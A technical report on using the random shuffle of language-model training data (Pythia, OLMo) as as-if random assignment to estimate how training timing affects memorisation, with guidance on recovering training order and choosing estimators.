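# Shuffled Training Order as As-If Random Assignment of Documents to Training Time

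## What a shuffled training order is, and what timing analyses take from it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of a text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, a small portion at a time. The training order is the sequence in which the model actually received the text during a training run. In most runs, developers shuffle the text randomly because they want each portion to resemble the whole collection.

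Shuffling also helps researchers study how the timing of a text in training affects what the model learns from it. Suppose a finished model predicts the texts from the last weeks of its training better than those from the first weeks. If chance alone decided which texts came late, the two groups contain the same mix of easy and hard writing, apart from random differences, and any gap larger than those differences could produce must come from timing. Researchers can reason this way only about models whose developers have published the training order and copies of the model saved during the run.

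### From documents to training steps

A tokeniser first cuts the characters into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The tokens belong to documents, such as web pages or files of computer code. Documents vary greatly in length and the hardware works best on blocks of equal size, so the developers' software joins documents end to end and cuts the result into packed sequences, which are blocks of a fixed number of tokens. One packed sequence can hold the end of a recipe, a whole forum post and the opening of a court ruling. A long book fills dozens of packed sequences, and the shuffle can scatter those sequences across the entire training run.

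So "order" here means the order of packed sequences. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) wanted to keep recency effects (better prediction of the data seen last in training) from distorting comparisons between models. To train the models on data in the same order, they had to use the same tokeniser, packed-sequence length and random seed (the number that starts the random-number generator).

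The model takes in packed sequences one batch at a time. After each batch the training program updates the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and that single update is a training step. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, give the standard rule for it, which in simplified notation is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \cdot \nabla L(w_{\text{old}};\, B)$$

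where $w$ stands for the weights, $B$ for the batch, $L$ for the loss (a score of how badly the model predicts the batch), $\nabla L$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales the size of the update. Every packed sequence thus has an assignment step, the training step at which the run used it. Lesci and colleagues call it the treatment step. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some step, and an epoch is one complete pass through the dataset.

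### Pythia and OLMo

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) is a suite of 16 models built for research on training. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, each trained once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy of the Pile without its near-duplicates. Within each data version, all eight sizes received the same sequences in the same order. Each run lasts 143,000 steps, with a batch of 1,024 packed sequences of 2,048 tokens at each step, for a total of about 300 billion tokens in some 146 million sequences. A run therefore ends before using all of the standard Pile, which holds 334 billion tokens, but goes through the deduplicated Pile, which holds 207 billion, about one and a half times. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one at the start, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps. The data loader stores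 the order in index arrays, and a public script replays it step by step.

OLMo is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and its runs are much longer. The first and main training stage of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was one epoch over roughly 4 trillion tokens, according to *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026). *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints of that model up to step 928,646. For the next generation, *Olmo 3* (2025) announces the release of all intermediate checkpoints and the tokens the developers actually trained on. Olmo 3's base training has three stages, each with its own data mix. The first lasts about 1.4 million steps, the second about 47,600 and the third about 11,900.

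Much of the work on these suites does not use the shuffle. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), for instance, studies the order in which abilities emerge by giving one fixed set of tests to a series of checkpoints. It covers Pythia, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 because their public checkpoints are dense. A timing analysis, in this report's sense, uses a single checkpoint to compare texts that have different assignment steps.

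### Why compare early text with late text

The direct way to measure a text's effect on a model is to train the model twice, once with the text and once without, but this is expensive. One run of the 12-billion-parameter Pythia took 72,300 GPU-hours, and Biderman and colleagues estimated that training with 25 random seeds would cost about $10 million. A single pair of runs also gives only a noisy estimate of the effect of one text or one batch of texts.

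Lesci and colleagues also raise an objection to retraining that a larger budget would not remove. Studies that retrain usually average over many runs with different data orders and starting weights. The average describes an architecture rather than the particular released model, which is what a person worried about a leaked phone number wants to know about.

Timing comparisons need no new training because the checkpoints and the training order already exist. The analyst measures how well each checkpoint predicts a sample of texts. Lesci and colleagues drew 14,300 packed sequences from Pythia's training data and 2,000 from held-out text, and scored them at 96 checkpoints. Computing these roughly 1.6 million scores per model takes very little computation compared with a training run.

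### As-if random and really random

The phrase "as-if random" comes from the study of natural experiments in the social sciences. Titiunik (2021), in *Natural Experiments*, quotes a definition by the political scientist Thad Dunning, in which nobody randomised the subjects but the researcher can make "a credible claim" that their assignment to one condition or another is "as if" random. One of her examples is Copenhagen, which in 1996 chose four of its 15 new districts to try out local administration. A researcher later compared voter turnout in those four with turnout elsewhere. Officials had picked the four to be representative of the city, so the researcher has to argue that their choice was as good as a lottery.

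After the 2002 election, each Texas state senator drew a slip of paper from a bowl to determine whether their coming term would last two or four years. Because the draw was random, no one needs to argue that diligent senators weren't deliberately given the longer terms. Titiunik calls this kind of arrangement a randomised third-party experiment. Someone other than the researcher designs and runs the assignment, the researcher can find out the probabilities, and a physical device keeps the assignment unrelated to how the units would respond.

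A seeded shuffle fits that description well. The developers did the shuffling and published the code, and the random-number generator never receives the text as input, so it cannot sort documents by content, such as by putting recipes early and court rulings late. The seed determines the whole order reproducibly, but this does no harm as long as nobody chose the seed by looking at where it put documents. By contrast, a run that uses web pages in the order a crawler saved them has a haphazard order, which is not enough. Titiunik's example of a fan aimed at a stack of paper applications shows why. If the stack is in alphabetical order and the top sheets fly off first, the sheets on the floor over-represent the start of the alphabet, along with any traits associated with those surnames.

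The assignment is called "as-if" random partly because no one randomised the order for the study. Dunning (2012), in *Standard natural experiments*, counts both random and as-if random assignment as natural experiments, provided that no experimenter planned it, and remarks that such cases are "not so much designed as discovered". Titiunik reserves the term "natural experiment" for assignments whose mechanism the researcher does not know, which would exclude a public shuffle.

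The better reason for the "as-if" is that the shuffle may have randomised something other than what the analyst studies. The loader shuffled packed sequences, but an analyst may study documents, or a fact that thousands of documents repeat, and such a fact has no single position in the order for a shuffle to assign. *When Natural Experiments Are Neither Natural nor Experiments* describes the same problem in four social-science studies. In each, randomly assigning the intervention was not enough to give an unbiased estimate of the effect. With a seeded shuffle, too, the randomisation is rarely the weak point. Problems are more likely to lie in what the developers shuffled and what the analyst computed from it.

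### The assumption in symbols

Write $G(x)$ for the assignment step of a packed sequence $x$, and $X$ for content. The assumption is that

$$P(G = g \mid X = x) \ \text{ is the same for every } x,$$

at every step $g$. The probability here runs over the shuffles that the loader could have produced, with the texts themselves held fixed. For a packed sequence that a single-pass run of Pythia's length uses, it is 1 in 143,000 at each step, whatever the sequence contains.

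Bayes' rule turns the statement around:

$$P(X = x \mid G = g) = \frac{P(G = g \mid X = x)\,P(X = x)}{P(G = g)} = P(X = x).$$

The second equality holds because a probability that is the same for every $x$ must equal its own average, $P(G = g)$. This means that the texts at any given step are a fair sample of all the texts. Lesci and colleagues state the assumption in this second form, which analysts rely on when they compare the average scores of early and late texts.

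A full shuffle gives a stronger property than the displayed assumption. It makes all orders of the packed sequences equally likely, or nearly so, which makes the positions exchangeable, meaning that one could permute them among the texts without changing the probability of the data. Exchangeability implies the displayed assumption, but not the reverse. For example, a loader could keep its files in a fixed order, start at a random point and wrap around at the end. Every text would have the same chance of landing at every step, so the assumption would hold. But neighbouring texts would stay together, so if all the poetry were in one file, it would all come early or all come late. Averages over many such runs would be fine, but the result from one run would be far less certain than one would expect from the number of texts.

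Real training runs can depart from as-if random assignment in three main ways. Duplicated texts appear at several training steps, repeated epochs make every document appear at several steps, and stages with different data mixes make a document's step depend directly on its content.

### Potential outcomes, with four texts

Lesci and colleagues define a timing effect using a notation from statistics. The potential outcome $Y_c(x; g)$ is the score that checkpoint $c$ would reach on text $x$ if the run had used $x$ at step $g$. Setting $g = \infty$ means never training on $x$. Each text has a potential outcome for every step, but a single run reveals only the one at the actual assignment step, and the rest are counterfactual. Statisticians use the term "consistency" for the equality between the observed score and the potential outcome at the actual assignment step.

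Consider an example with four texts, two early slots and two late slots. The scores below are invented. Each is an average log-probability per token at the end of the run, so a number closer to zero means a better prediction.

| Text | Early | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Recipe | −2.0 | −1.7 | −2.2 |
| Court ruling | −2.6 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| Poem | −3.4 | −2.8 | −3.5 |
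| *Average* | −2.15 | −1.80 | −2.30 |

The true average effect of late rather than early use is 0.35, but no one ever sees the full table. If a run uses the licence and the recipe late, for example, the analyst sees only −0.5 and −1.7 for those two and −2.6 and −3.4 for the others. The late-minus-early gap is then 1.90, more than five times the true effect, because the easy texts happened to come late.

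The six ways to fill the slots give gaps of 1.90, 1.35, 0.65, 0.05, −0.65 and −1.20, and their average is exactly 0.35. Random assignment guarantees only that the comparison is right on average over the shuffles that might have happened. That guarantee is nearly useless with four texts, since two of the six shuffles give a gap with the wrong sign. The gaps vary much less between shuffles when there are tens of thousands of texts, so the comparison from a single shuffle becomes useful.

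If the loader instead reads its files in a fixed order that always puts the court ruling and the poem last, every rerun gives −1.20. Adding more texts of the same kinds in the same order would make the analyst more confident in the wrong answer.

The table also makes the simplifying assumption that each entry depends only on the slot of its own text. In a real run, moving the poem also changes the weights used to predict the court ruling. With 146 million packed sequences, the spillover from one to another is presumably tiny unless one is a copy of the other.

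### When, whether and what

Three questions about training data sound alike, and the shuffle bears on them very differently.

The first question is how the score depends on *when* the run used the text. Answering it means comparing $Y_c(x; g)$ with $Y_c(x; g')$ for two steps $g$ and $g'$ at which the run could have used the text, both no later than the checkpoint. Random order is enough to answer it on average, because the texts at $g$ and the texts at $g'$ are samples from the same pool.

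Even so, two teams have reached opposite conclusions about whether Pythia's training order affects memorisation. Biderman and colleagues expected the model to memorise more of the text it saw late in training. They gave it the first 32 tokens of each packed sequence and checked whether it produced the next 32 exactly. The number of successes per batch fitted a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur at a constant rate, so they concluded that order has little effect. Lesci and colleagues measured log-probability and found that order matters considerably. The immediate gain from training on a text was larger early in the run, when the learning rate was high, but the gain that remained at the end of the first epoch was largest for the most recent texts. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they used different metrics and statistical methods.

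That seems likely, because exact recitation of 32 tokens is a crude measure, and a modest rise in log-probability will seldom turn a failed recitation into a perfect one. The Poisson check is also poor at detecting a slow drift, because it pools the counts from all batches and ignores their order, so a drift would only slightly increase the spread. Neither team's result casts doubt on the shuffle.

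The second question is what difference it made *whether* the model trained on the text at all. Lesci and colleagues call this difference, $Y_c(x; g) - Y_c(x; \infty)$, counterfactual memorisation. An analyst cannot estimate it from trained texts alone. In the table, the gap of 0.35 arises because late use adds 0.50 and early use adds 0.15, but an analyst who sees only trained texts could not distinguish this from a case in which late training does nothing and early training does harm. Before the run ends, the analyst can compare trained texts with texts whose step has not yet come, which the shuffle makes comparable. After the last step, the analyst has to use a validation set, which is text that the developers held out of training. Its comparability, and therefore the choice of estimator, depends on details of how they picked it. For example, Lesci and colleagues mention developers who remove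 duplicates from the training set but leave them in the validation set.

The third question is how the content of the training text shapes the model. The shuffle randomises only the positions of documents, not their content. Biderman and colleagues tested arithmetic on numbers that are common in the Pile and on numbers that are rare. For the 12-billion-parameter model, given four worked examples, the gap in multiplication performance between the most common and the least common tenth grew from 13.2 at step 13,000 to 75.6 at the end of training. This could reflect frequency, but common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Even a perfect shuffle cannot separate the two explanations.

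Studying the effect of content requires changing the content, as Biderman and colleagues did in another experiment, on gender bias. They took checkpoints of four models trained on deduplicated data, saved 21 billion tokens before the end of training, and repeated the rest of the training on the same data in the same order, but with masculine pronouns replaced by feminine ones. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model ties pronouns to stereotyped occupations, all four retrained models gave fewer stereotyped answers than the originals. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite.

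## Recovering the order that was actually used

Every timing analysis begins by looking up the assignment step of each packed sequence. Mistakes in the lookup are hard to notice because a wrong shuffle looks as random as the right one. Positions from a wrong shuffle are unrelated to when the model trained on each sequence, so the analyst finds no gap between early and late text and may conclude that timing does not matter.

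### The three arrays behind Pythia

EleutherAI, the research group that built Pythia, trained it with GPT-NeoX, a program that grew out of NVIDIA's Megatron. Before training begins, the data loader builds three arrays, which NVIDIA's *datasets package* calls the document, sample and shuffle indices. EleutherAI's *gpt2_dataset.py*, in a 2024 version newer than the one that trained Pythia, uses these names:

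- `doc_idx` lists the documents in random order.
- `sample_idx` marks where each packed sequence begins. The loader joins the documents in the order of `doc_idx` and cuts the result into equal lengths. Each entry gives a place in `doc_idx` and the number of tokens to skip within that document.
- `shuffle_idx` lists the packed sequences in random order, and the run takes them in that order.

The first shuffle decides which documents end up side by side in a sequence, and the second decides when the run uses the sequence.

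Suppose there are four very short documents: a court ruling of 6 tokens, a recipe of 5, a software licence of 3 and a poem of 3. The sequence length is 4, and `doc_idx` happens to come out in the order just given. Each sequence actually holds five tokens, because the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and four predictions need five tokens. The last token of one sequence therefore reappears as the first token of the next. (For the same reason, Pythia's sequences of 2,048 tokens take up 2,049 in the data files.) The 17 tokens give four sequences. If `shuffle_idx` comes out as 2, 0, 3, 1 and each batch holds two sequences, the run looks like this:

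| Sequence | Entry in `sample_idx` | Contents | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | ruling 1–5 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 4) | ruling 5–6, recipe 1–3 | 2 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | recipe 3–5, licence 1–2 | 1 |
| 3 | (2, 1) | licence 2–3, poem 1–3 | 2 |

Only the poem has a single training step. The model trains on the end of the recipe before its beginning.

It is easy to read `shuffle_idx` backwards. Its first entry is 2, which means that the run uses sequence 2 first. It does not mean that sequence 0 goes to position 2. In this example the backward reading puts all four sequences at the wrong step. To look up when the run used a given sequence, the analyst has to invert the array. In Pythia, the sequence at position $i$ of the shuffled list, counting from zero, has the assignment step

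$$g = \lfloor i / 1024 \rfloor + 1,$$

so the checkpoint saved at step 1,000 has trained on positions 0 to 1,023,999.

EleutherAI's *Pile Preshuffled Seeds* contains the three arrays for ten shuffles. The shuffles come from PolyPythias, a set of smaller Pythia models that EleutherAI retrained with other random seeds. At four bytes per entry, the file sizes imply about 210 million documents and 162 million packed sequences. A run never reaches about a tenth of those sequences. The file names contain the same base seed, 1234, for all ten shuffles, so only the directory name identifies the shuffle. The GPT-NeoX loader reuses any index file whose name matches its settings, so a file copied from the wrong directory would load without a warning.

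### OLMo shuffles sequences but not documents

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) published the final training order for its first OLMo models. The models' code repository, *OLMo*, links to the order files, which are named `global_indices.npy`, and includes a short script that prints the contents of any batch. For the 7-billion-parameter model, each batch uses the next 2,048 entries in the file, and each entry is the index of a 2,048-token sequence.

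OLMo-core, AI2's newer training library, shows how a loader produces such a file. Its simplest setting, called "concatenate and chunk" in *Datasets and Data loading*, joins the documents in the order they appear in the data files and cuts the result into sequences. This setting has no counterpart to `doc_idx`. MaxText, another library that can read these files, cuts each file separately and drops the leftover tokens at its end, which matches OLMo-core according to a comment in MaxText's code. No sequence therefore spans two files, and short documents next to each other in a file usually land in the same sequence. If a file lists the pages of one website together, many sequences will hold several pages from that site.

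The loader then numbers the sequences and shuffles the numbers. According to OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.data_loader*, the seed for this shuffle is the run's data seed plus the epoch number. The default data seed is 0, but a run can set another, so the analyst needs that run's configuration. Because the two numbers are added, a run with data seed 5 has the same shuffle in its second epoch as a run on the same data with seed 6 has in its first. Two runs with neighbouring seeds are therefore not independent if the one with the lower seed lasts more than one epoch.

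The `chunk_size` setting determines whether neighbouring sequences stay together. The loader scatters them at the default value of 1 and shuffles whole blocks of consecutive sequences at higher values. The library raises the value automatically when a dataset's maximum sequence length exceeds the current sequence length. With sequences of 2,048 tokens and a maximum of 8,192, the loader keeps each block of four consecutive sequences together. The four are then close to a single random draw, which matters for standard errors.

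Some other settings in the library make timing depend on content. One trains on sequences of varying length and can change the mix of lengths during an epoch, so that long and short documents come at different times. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.data.composable.data_loader* includes an option that takes data sources one after another. Knowing that a model was trained with OLMo-core is therefore not enough to conclude that its order was a full shuffle.

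### A document has no single step

A book of 100,000 tokens fills about 49 sequences of Pythia's length. If the shuffle scatters $n$ sequences uniformly over $T$ steps, the expected first and last positions are

$$\frac{T}{n+1} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{nT}{n+1}.$$

With $n = 49$ and $T = 143{,}000$, the first passage should come near step 2,900 and the last near step 140,100. About 3 per cent of such books would still be entirely unused at step 10,000. At the halfway checkpoint, the model has typically trained on 21 to 28 of the 49 passages, in jumbled order.

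If an analyst dates each document by the step at which it first appears in training, the date depends on the document's length. The expected first step is 71,500 for a document that fits in one sequence, 47,667 for one that fills two, and 2,860 for the book. Sorting documents this way puts books and long court rulings early and forum posts later, even though the shuffle treated every sequence alike. The last step has the opposite bias. The average step has neither bias, but it varies much less for long documents. Its standard deviation is about 5,900 steps for the book and 41,300 for a document in a single sequence, so a group of very early or very late documents would contain almost no books.

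The remedy is to keep the packed sequence as the unit and compare passages. The analyst can still study books, for example by comparing the early passages of many books with their late ones. Each book then appears on both sides of the comparison, which removes differences between books.

Several short documents, such as forum posts, can share one training sequence. The average document in the standard Pile has about 1,600 tokens, judging by the sizes of the index files, and many are much shorter. Documents in the same sequence are all assigned to the same training step, so they are not separate draws, and standard errors have to allow for that.

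The cuts also affect how to score a text. In the plain "concatenate and chunk" setting, the model's context for each document includes whatever came before it in the same sequence. When a cut falls in the middle of a book, the model trains on the passage after the cut without the earlier chapters. Scoring the book from its first token therefore gives the model context for that passage that it did not have in training.

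### Why the same seed can give a different order

The example with four documents shows why Magnusson and colleagues had to fix more than the seed. A different tokeniser might split the ruling into 7 tokens instead of 6, which would move every later cut by one token. With a sequence length of 3, the same 17 tokens would give five sequences instead of four, so the loader would shuffle a different list.

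The order also depends on the code. The same seed gives different shuffles in GPT-NeoX and OLMo-core because they use different NumPy random number generators. GPT-NeoX uses a single generator to shuffle first the documents and then the sequences. Adding one document changes how many random numbers the first shuffle uses, which changes the second shuffle too.

Even the planned length of the run can change the order. The 2024 loader works out how many epochs the run will need, then lists every document once per epoch and shuffles the whole list. If a developer extends the plan from 0.9 epochs to 1.1, the list doubles and different text comes at step 1.

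For these reasons EleutherAI advised users to download its tokenised files rather than tokenise the Pile again. OLMo-core stores a fingerprint of the dataset with each checkpoint. If the data has changed when someone resumes the run, the loader stops with an error warning that continuing "will probably result in a different data order".

### A model that followed another model's order

The clearest known failure concerns pythia-2.8b-deduped, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters that, according to its documentation, was trained on the deduplicated Pile. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) sought to prove that one model derives from another, using a test that relies on recency effects. They scored 100,000 random 64-token passages with the model under test. To correct for how predictable each passage is in general,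 they subtracted a second model's score, where the second model was trained in an independent order. They then correlated the result with position in a published training order. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the order and the model were unrelated.

| Model | p against the standard order | p against the deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-1.4b-deduped | 0.96 | 5.4 × 10⁻²³ |
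| pythia-12b-deduped | 0.93 | 7.6 × 10⁻¹⁵⁸ |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped, first release | 0.73 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped, current release | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| pythia-2.8b | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |

The current pythia-2.8b-deduped correlates with the order of the standard Pile but has no detectable correlation with the deduplicated order (p = 0.91 and 0.81 for the two epochs tested separately). Kuditipudi and colleagues conclude that the model was trained on the standard Pile. Its first release does correlate with the deduplicated order, so the error occurred in the second training run or the upload that followed. Anyone who had paired the current model with the deduplicated order would have found no effect of timing and had no reason to suspect that the model was mislabeled.

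*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated write-up, then tried to settle the matter by repeating the start of the training run. It started from the published initial weights, trained on each version of the Pile in the original software environment, and measured how far the resulting weights were from the published checkpoints. The standard Pile came closer in every comparison that included both versions. On 16 graphics processors, for example, the distance was 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. In a control test on pythia-70m-deduped, whose label nobody doubts, the deduplicated Pile came closer, at 113 against 122 after 1,000 steps.

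None of these runs matched the published weights exactly. On the standard Pile, changing the hardware arrangement moved the distance from 2.36 to 3.75, a larger change than switching datasets produced. The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive". It would be weak by itself, but the direction of the difference was always the same for the 2.8-billion-parameter model and reversed in the control, as expected. Together with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰, this makes another explanation unlikely.

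The write-up also reported that the repository for the standard pythia-2.8b was corrupt. At every step, one set of its files had the same weights as pythia-2.8b-deduped, and another set was almost identical to that model's final checkpoint. This probably explains why the two current 2.8b models have such similar p-values in the table, because Kuditipudi and colleagues may have tested nearly the same weights twice. EleutherAI was repairing the files when the write-up appeared, so the weights a researcher has for pythia-2.8b may depend on when they were downloaded.

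### Other faults in the Pythia files

EleutherAI distributes the Pile in an ordinary tokenised form and in a "preshuffled" one, which, according to the same write-up, is one continuous stream of tokens without document boundaries. The name doesn't make clear whether a loader should shuffle the data again. EleutherAI's viewing script treats the data as already in training order and takes consecutive blocks of 1,024 sequences. The write-up also reports training the 70-million-parameter model for 128 steps both with and without a further shuffle. The two results were almost equally close to the published checkpoint, so comparing weights that early in training cannot settle whether the data should be shuffled again.

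The card for the PolyPythias arrays directs users to the preshuffled files. But an array that lists 210 million documents cannot index a file that contains only one document. Before combining the arrays with the token file, the analyst should check that the arrays list the same number of documents as the file contains.

The Pythia repository records two further problems. In issue 175, *No EOD Tokens in EleutherAI/pile-deduped-pythia-preshuffled*, markschoene reported that the deduplicated preshuffled data has no end-of-document tokens. The tokeniser gives that token the number 0, but the smallest number in a training loop was 2. pietrolesci had noticed the same absence in a small sample, in *Sequence "packing" logic*. The second problem is in the viewing script's instructions on how it indexes the data, which pull request 176 proposes to correct. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / EleutherAI/pythia issues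 and pull requests* listed both as open in about November 2024. An analyst should assume that both problems remain and test for them directly.

How much the missing tokens matter depends on when they went missing. If the original run never had them, the published file is accurate but doesn't show where documents begin and end. If someone removed them afterwards and then cut the stream into sequences again, each missing token would shift every later cut by one token, and after about 2,000 documents the cuts would be off by a full sequence. We can test this by measuring the probability the model gives the end-of-document token where a document ends, which should be almost zero if the model never had to predict that token in training.

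Step labels can also mislead. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* explains that in the first release, the models with 160 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters trained on batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, a third-party note, adds that these runs lasted 71,500 steps and that EleutherAI doubled the labels to match the other models in tokens, so the checkpoint labelled step 1,000 is really step 500. The note also reports that the repositories pythia-14m and pythia-31m held models trained on the deduplicated Pile until late February 2026 and now hold models trained on the standard Pile.

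### Which suites have a usable order

As of October 2026, only a few model suites have a training order that outsiders can use. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that there are not more because developers may withhold training data over copyright liability or competition, even when they release the weights.

| Suite | What an analyst can use | What is missing or needs care |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Tokenised data for both versions of the Pile, and a viewing script | Document boundaries in the preshuffled data; the label of pythia-2.8b-deduped |
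| PolyPythias | Index arrays for ten shuffles | A check that the arrays fit the token file |
| OLMo 1B, 7B and 7B Twin | Finished order files, for both epochs of the 7B | Little, for the epochs with files |
| OLMo-1.7 | First-epoch order | Second-epoch order |
| OLMo 2 | Data, code and checkpoints | The order may need reconstruction |
| Olmo 3 | Data, code and checkpoints | Seed and loader settings for each stage |

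Because the second-epoch order for OLMo-1.7 was unavailable, Kuditipudi and colleagues had to test fine-tuned versions of the model with text from the first epoch, which leaves a weaker trace. They used 5 million sequences, whereas 1 million were enough for the other OLMo models.

They did analyse the first stage of OLMo 2, and they thank two OLMo 2 developers for help reconstructing the OLMo training data. Unusually, AI2 also released, for two OLMo 2 models, three checkpoints that trained on different shuffles of the same final 50 billion tokens. An analyst can use these to see how much a result changes when only the order of those tokens changes.

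Olmo 3's data loader is deterministic, so the order of a stage depends only on the data files in their original sequence, the seed, the sequence length and the chunk size. The analyst has to take these from each run's configuration. If AI2 built a stage's mixture with OLMo-core's mixing tool, that tool has its own seed, which controls how it rounds fractional token counts, according to OLMo-core's *Data Mixing*.

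Publishing the order without the text is of little use. *This data is from 13B-en training* includes the shuffled indices for a 13-billion-parameter English model, but for the dataset itself it gives only a path on the training cluster.

### A checklist before the first comparison

1. Record the exact version of the model repository and a checksum of the weight files. A model's name is not enough.
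2. Obtain the developers' tokenised files. Write down the tokeniser, sequence length, batch size, seed, number of epochs, packing method and chunk size, together with the version of the loader.
3. Confirm that the index arrays and the token files agree on the number of documents and sequences. Each sequence number should occur exactly once in the shuffle array.
4. Print a few sequences from the first step, from the middle and from the last step. They should have the expected length and read as ordinary text. Note whether end-of-document tokens are present.
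5. Invert the shuffle array before looking up steps, and check one sequence by hand in both directions.
6. Choose a checkpoint in mid-run and score sequences from the 100 steps before it and the 100 steps after it. The model should predict the earlier group better, because it has just trained on those sequences. If there is no gap, suspect the order first.
7. Repeat that test with the order of a sister model. A gap there means that a label is wrong or that the two orders are not independent.
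8. Store the data with one row per packed sequence, including its step and the documents that it contains. Score each sequence exactly as the run cut it.

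## Choosing the comparison and the assumption it needs

With the training order and a set of scores, an analyst can compare texts from different training steps at one checkpoint, compare trained text with held-out text, or compare how the scores of trained and held-out text change over time. The shuffle alone justifies the first comparison, but the other two also depend on where the held-out text came from.

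All of these comparisons concern counterfactual memorisation, averaged over the texts that the run used at one step:

$$\tau_{g,c} = \mathbb{E}_{x:\,G(x)=g}\big[\,Y_c(x;g) - Y_c(x;\infty)\,\big].$$

Lesci and colleagues estimate an average effect because nobody can observe a model's score on the same text both with and without training on it. They call the effect instantaneous at the checkpoint right after the model trains on the text, persistent at later checkpoints, and residual at the end of the run.

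### Comparing training steps at one checkpoint

Write $\bar Y_c(g)$ for the average score, at checkpoint $c$, of a sample of texts from step $g$. For two steps $g$ and $g'$, both no later than $c$,

$$\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_c(g') \quad \text{estimates} \quad \tau_{g,c} - \tau_{g',c}.$$

Because the order is random, the two groups would have had the same average score, apart from chance, if the run had trained on neither. Subtracting one group's average from the other's therefore cancels that part of the score. As in the earlier example with four texts, the comparison measures only the gap between late and early use, not what either adds compared with no training.

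Kuditipudi and colleagues used a version of this comparison that includes every step at once, by computing the correlation between log-probability and position in the training order. In the Pythia and OLMo runs they tested, the correlation was typically between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of $r$ in a sample of $n$ texts is about $r\sqrt{n}$ standard errors from zero. With 10,000 texts, a correlation of 0.01 is only one standard error from zero, too few to detect it, but with a million texts it is ten standard errors away and easy to detect.

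Kuditipudi and colleagues used a second model to correct for each text's general predictability, which let them reach similar p-values with about a tenth of the text. The comparison needs no held-out text and assumes only that the positions are exchangeable, which a permutation test also requires.

### Comparing trained text with held-out text

To learn what difference it made to train on a text at all, the analyst needs untrained text. The difference estimator of Lesci and colleagues is

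$$\hat\tau^{\,\text{diff}}_{g,c} = \bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_c(\infty),$$

where $\bar Y_c(\infty)$ is the average score of the validation set. It is unbiased under their first assumption, which is that all texts are independent draws from one distribution and that chance assigns them to training steps or to the validation set. The shuffle secures only part of this. It decides which training step a text gets, but the developers usually set the validation text aside before the shuffle, by a procedure of their own.

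The example that Lesci and colleagues give, of developers who remove duplicates only from the training set, shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that the validation set still contains the same software licence hundreds of times. Licences are easy to predict, so the validation set gets better scores than the training set for reasons unrelated to training. With invented average log-probabilities per token, the scores might be:

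| | Checkpoint before the run used the group | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | −2.40 | −2.15 | +0.25 |
| Held-out text | −2.30 | −2.10 | +0.20 |

At the later checkpoint, the difference estimator gives −2.15 − (−2.10) = −0.05. Taken at face value, this means training on the texts made the model worse at predicting them.

Often the analyst can avoid the problem by using texts that the run has not reached yet, since their place in the order is random. This can work even at the end of a run if it stops before using all of its data. The standard Pythia runs leave a random tenth or so of the packed sequences unused. If the analyst can recover the order past the last step, those sequences make a better comparison group than any validation set. Some of them continue books or long rulings that the run used in part, and the analyst should leave those out. The runs on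 the deduplicated Pile leave no unused sequences, because they go through all of their data.

### Comparing changes over time

The difference-in-differences estimator compares how much the two groups improved:

$$\hat\tau^{\,\text{did}}_{g,c} = \big(\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big).$$

Here $g-1$ is the last checkpoint before the run used the texts. In the table, the training text improved by 0.25 and the held-out text by 0.20, so the estimate is +0.05. The held-out text's head start cancels because it is present at both checkpoints.

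This estimator rests on two assumptions. Parallel trends means that, without training on them, the texts from step $g$ would have improved on average by as much as the held-out texts did. In symbols, for all checkpoints $c$ and $c'$ from $g-1$ onwards,

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) - Y_{c'}(x;\infty) \mid G(x)=g] = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) - Y_{c'}(x;\infty) \mid G(x)=\infty].$$

No anticipation means that training on a text has no effect before it happens. For every $c < g$,

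$$\mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;g) \mid G(x)=g] = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) \mid G(x)=g].$$

The no-anticipation assumption holds almost automatically for a text that occurs only once, because the weights at step $g-1$ depend only on earlier batches, but it fails if one of those batches contains a copy of the text.

A little algebra shows why parallel trends is weaker than random sampling. Let $b_c$ be the gap that would separate the two groups at checkpoint $c$ if the run had used neither:

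$$b_c = \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) \mid G(x)=g] - \mathbb{E}[Y_c(x;\infty) \mid G(x)=\infty].$$

On average, the difference estimator gives $\tau_{g,c} + b_c$, and difference-in-differences gives $\tau_{g,c} + b_c - b_{g-1}$. Random sampling makes the gap $b_c$ zero at every checkpoint. Parallel trends only requires the gap to stay constant, and in the example it can stay at −0.10 without biasing difference-in-differences. Random sampling therefore implies parallel trends, but not the reverse.

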